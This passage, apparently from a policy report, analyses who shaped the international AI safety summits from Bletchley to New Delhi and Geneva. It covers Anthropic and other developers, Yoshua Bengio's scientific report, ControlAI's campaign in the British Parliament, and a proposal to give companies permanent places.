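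Among the developers, spending does not explain who signed. Microsoft and Google had promised billions and Anthropic had offered only an office and a business partnership, but all three made the same commitments and appeared at the same ceremony. Microsoft or Google may have gained something less visible from their spending, such as favourable treatment for a data centre. A light, voluntary text also suited the two companies, but it suited India just as well, and it suited smaller companies that had promised no investment.

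India's size as a market may have mattered more than the size of the companies. Anthropic announced during the summit that India had become its second-largest market, and Altman had said the same of ChatGPT the year before. Indian users do not necessarily bring in much revenue, since OpenAI had introduced a subscription there for less than $5 and later made it free for a year. But the companies plainly expected India to be important to their growth.

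In New Delhi, the developers needed the host's goodwill at least as much as the host needed them, unlike in the usual picture of big companies putting pressure on governments. A company that has just opened an office in a country may hesitate to criticise a summit its prime minister is hosting, especially if its rivals are on the same stage. Commercial success can give a safety-focused developer more access but also more to lose by using it. Amodei's speech about growth is consistent with this, though he may simply have believed that India had a lot to gain.

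While Anthropic's models became more capable and its value grew, the governments dropped the subject of severe risk, which it had named among its main concerns, and the companies adopted a reporting pledge that several of them could easily accept. This counts against both capability and market size as explanations for influence at the later summits. The hosts' aims and the change of government in Washington explain the results better.

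Work on severe risks may also have been moving away from the summits. California, New York and the EU were turning parts of the companies' safety policies into law, and the scientific report continued separately from the main summit declarations. A company could reasonably have decided that its time was better spent lobbying legislators than arguing over a voluntary declaration. Anthropic's requests after Paris suggest that it had not given up on the summits, but its influence there is only part of its influence on governments.

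### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland, which has a long tradition of hosting international negotiations, will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. No Swiss company competes with OpenAI or Anthropic at the frontier, so the Swiss government may be less concerned than France or India with promoting a national developer. DGA Group expects future hosts to emphasise practical local benefits and economic returns, as the last two did.

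Companies can also contribute to the agenda indirectly. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, held an official event in New Delhi on monitoring the effects of AI agents. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft gave a keynote, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind joined the panel, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum closed the event. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* lists standardised monitoring first among four lessons for the period before the next summit. If Swiss officials take up the idea, Microsoft and Google DeepMind will have been among the many who promoted it.

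Geneva is also the deadline for the usage data that companies promised in New Delhi. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI could meet it with the kind of research they were already publishing. Amazon and Meta would probably have to do more, so their reports will be a better test of whether the pledge changed anything.

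## Influence without building frontier models

Some people who didn't build frontier models influenced the summits. The British government chose a university professor to lead the scientific report agreed at Bletchley, and a small non-profit team devised the kind of policy that 16 companies promised at Seoul. These cases count against the idea that governments listen to organisations because they build frontier models. But other safety groups attended Bletchley without any visible effect on what governments and companies agreed.

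### Yoshua Bengio and the scientific report

Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. He has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and does not run an AI company.

Governments gave Bengio a narrow task. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), he and his fellow academics would summarise existing research on frontier AI, not produce new research or recommend policies. Representatives of the attending countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the secretariat.

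The first version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. According to The Logic, a Canadian news site, it concluded that the field was moving very fast but in no clear direction. The full report followed in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the advisory panel. But according to the report's abstract, the independent experts "collectively had full discretion" over the content.

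Britain's invitation to chair the report gave Bengio access, but there is no sign that the project was his idea. The British objectives of September 2023 already included a shared understanding of the risks, and Amodei and his co-authors proposed an expert panel in October. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes the UN's climate panel as the inspiration.

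Yoshua Bengio gained influence once he became chair of the International AI Safety Report. He and his colleagues could decide what to write about loss of control, whereas Anthropic and Meta could only ask governments to change a summit declaration. The choice of chair probably mattered too. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, shared the Turing Award with Bengio but thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated. He would presumably have produced a rather different report, even with the same advisory panel.

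The report also continued after Britain's turn as host. Britain agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent host, according to the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and Bengio stayed on as chair for 2025. He had much less effect on what governments declared. Mila, the research institute he founded, presented the report as a basis for discussion in Paris in its announcement, *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), but the governments there left the report's most severe risks out of their statement.

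Bengio's role is strong evidence that a person can be heard without building frontier models. But he was already one of the most respected researchers in the field, so building them might still help less eminent people be heard.

### Officials and advisers

The UK government announced its five objectives for Bletchley in the week that Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, Sunak's representatives for the summit, began formal talks with other countries and some frontier developers. Officials had therefore chosen the main topics before those talks. But the heads of three developers had already met Sunak in May and, according to the official account quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Their effect on the agenda is hard to separate from that of Sunak's advisers.

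The Citizens, a campaign group, argued in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that the summit dealt with far-off existential risks instead of present harms because of the people driving it. The case of Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, gives this some support, because he published his warning about the AI race in April 2023, before Sunak met the chief executives. But Sunak may have appointed him after deciding to focus on safety, so Hogarth's appointment alone is no better evidence of influence than Anthropic's invitation.

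Officials' influence on the texts is clearer because they wrote many of them. Much of the language in the Seoul commitments resembles the British paper of October 2023. Velasco and colleagues think the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts might lack. The different agendas in Paris and New Delhi fit this view, although the French and Indian governments also had different aims.

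Someone who worries about AI can become an official, rather than join a developer that hopes to persuade officials. This makes officials' influence relevant to the seat-at-the-table argument, though supporters of that argument could object that it doesn't show whom officials listen to. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes the British taskforce's call for people to "catalytically advance AI safety this year" by working in or with it. The taskforce followed the model of Britain's 2020 Vaccine Taskforce, with similar speed and delegated authority. Joining it was a way to affect policy without helping to build a frontier model, at least while the government was interested in safety.

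### Safety groups at Bletchley

The UK government's guest list for Bletchley includes the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks. None of them builds frontier models. Civil society representatives also joined the second day's meeting of leaders and developers, according to the UK government's summary, but the testing statement from that day names only governments and companies.

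The Alignment Research Center has the best claim to have influenced a summit text, because its testing team, now METR, devised the kind of frontier safety policy that companies promised at Seoul. Few companies have a comparable claim, although Anthropic helped by adopting the idea first.

The Center for AI Safety's influence is harder to assess. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Bletchley Declaration refers to catastrophic harm but does not mention extinction. The center's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the week after the summit, reports the results without claiming credit for any of them. Advocacy groups usually mention their successes, so this is mild evidence that the center had no direct effect on the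 declaration's text. The newsletter also discloses that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI, so the center was not entirely separate from the developers.

No summit declaration included the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested. Its letter may have helped make ministers take severe risks seriously, but the other events of spring 2023 may have done so too.

Some of the safety groups' concerns did come up in the discussions. Participants at Bletchley suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, that governments should test models early in training, and that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have an off-switch. They agreed to return to such ideas at later summits, but neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris statement required any of them. The British summary does not list who made each suggestion,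 so they may have come from a safety group, a minister or a developer.

### ControlAI and the British Parliament

The safety groups at Bletchley had a host that already wanted to discuss severe risks. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, had to create that interest itself. In late 2024 its staff began emailing British lawmakers they had no previous contact with. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an ally, gave an early count of about 60 meetings and 20 signatures on a statement about the risk of extinction.

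The campaign has since grown. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza) reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026 and that ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About three staff worked on the British campaign. Some lawmakers signed without a meeting, so dividing signatures by meetings would overstate how often meetings led to signatures. About 48.5% of the lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) also gives a rate of roughly one in two.

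These figures come from ControlAI and its supporters. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of about 45 members of Parliament a year. ControlAI's total is about 94 lawmakers a year, but this includes members of the devolved legislatures. Zero Hour counted only Westminster, and on that basis ControlAI gained about 70 a year, which is still fast for a little-known cause.

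Signing commits lawmakers to fairly little, so the legislation that followed is better evidence of influence. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill covers any system capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the resources needed to build such a system.

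ControlAI therefore wrote a legislative text without having a model of its own. But Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

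Companies got far more meetings with ministers than ControlAI did. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, Google and Google DeepMind had 37 meetings, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. The comparison with ControlAI is not quite fair, because it had concentrated on backbenchers. The counts also don't show that ministers were looking for frontier developers in particular, because more than 50 organisations had such meetings and very few companies build frontier models.

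The contrast between Parliament and ministers became less sharp in November 2026. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on the principle that people must always keep control of AI systems. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Britain launched at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute and which does not build frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports the institute's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this remained highly uncertain.

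The proposed compact partly matches the lawmakers' September request but falls well short of a ban. Burnham also had reasons independent of ControlAI, including the institute's letter and a recent, possibly AI-assisted cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry.

Two days before the hearing, Burnham spoke to Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Altman of OpenAI. The heads of the same three companies had met Sunak in May 2023. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress concerned them. He could get independent advice from the institute, but he still wanted to hear from the people who knew about unreleased work.

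### What only developers could offer

Supporters of the seat-at-the-table argument can accept everything outsiders achieved and still argue that building models matters, because outsiders needed developers to act on the problems they defined. Bengio could describe a danger and ControlAI could propose a law against it, but neither could give the government a new model to test. Only a developer could sign a commitment about its own conduct, or find out whether a safeguard was workable in a company under commercial pressure.

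For testing, the government largely depended on companies' willingness to cooperate. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights noted that developers dealt with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute had no statutory power, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Regulators could neither test a model before release nor block it.

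But companies did not have to be safety-focused to agree to testing. Meta, Mistral and xAI all joined the Bletchley testing statement, while Anthropic later released Claude 3 without letting the institute test it first. A company can also offer only its own models, and there would have been no Claude models to test if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's cooperation may have helped the institute learn how to test other companies' models, though another developer could have given it the same practice. Governments have good reason to consult existing developers because their models need testing, but that is little reason for a safety organisation to start building frontier models.

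When Anthropic signs a commitment, it restricts its own conduct, which would not need restricting if it built no frontier models. Its signature helps improve other companies' conduct only if they follow its example or find it harder to refuse to sign.

Safety-focused developers are harder to replace when a safeguard needs a company to try it first. Anthropic wrote the first frontier safety policy, which gave critics a set of promises to hold it to. A company that thought the risks were remote would have had little reason to write one. OpenAI or Google DeepMind might have gone first instead, but whichever company did so would have had to take severe risks fairly seriously.

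A developer can also weaken the case for a safeguard by abandoning it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its rivals could point out that even the company best known for safety had found the promise too burdensome. A campaign group can't undermine its own proposal this way, because it doesn't develop models.

Governments could also pass laws so that they depend less on companies' willingness to cooperate. The human rights committee, which Sobel chairs, recommended an independent body with powers to set codes of practice and transparency requirements and to punish breaches. Officials would still need technical help from developers, but cooperation would no longer be voluntary.

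### A proposal for permanent company places

In an Oxford-led memo of early 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed giving developers a more secure role in the summits. They would divide the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would bring together a core group of countries to address the governance of advanced AI. These countries would be chosen for factors such as their AI capabilities and their authority over leading developers. Velasco and colleagues suggested 16 possible members, including China, the United States and the EU. Track 2 would let a wider group discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

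The leading AI companies would be guaranteed a place in Track 1, possibly as observers if only countries could be full members. They would have no formal control, because the countries would decide the track's agenda and the host would keep the final say over what its summit produced.

One of the memo's nine main authors, Don Wallace, worked at Google DeepMind, which would have been an obvious candidate for one of these places. No other frontier developer had an author on the memo. This is a clear conflict of interest, but the proposal was not simply a company's request, since most of the authors worked at universities and research institutes. The secondary authors included Bengio and Imane Bello of the Future of Life Institute, and organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

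The memo justifies the companies' places by their role in developing advanced AI and does not require a good safety record, so Meta or xAI could qualify as easily as Anthropic. Safety groups that don't build frontier models, such as the Alignment Research Center, would have no comparable guarantee of a place in Track 1, though the memo calls for expert input and says that civil society brings essential perspectives.

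The memo also recommended that the series keep advanced AI as its core focus, advice that India did not follow in New Delhi.
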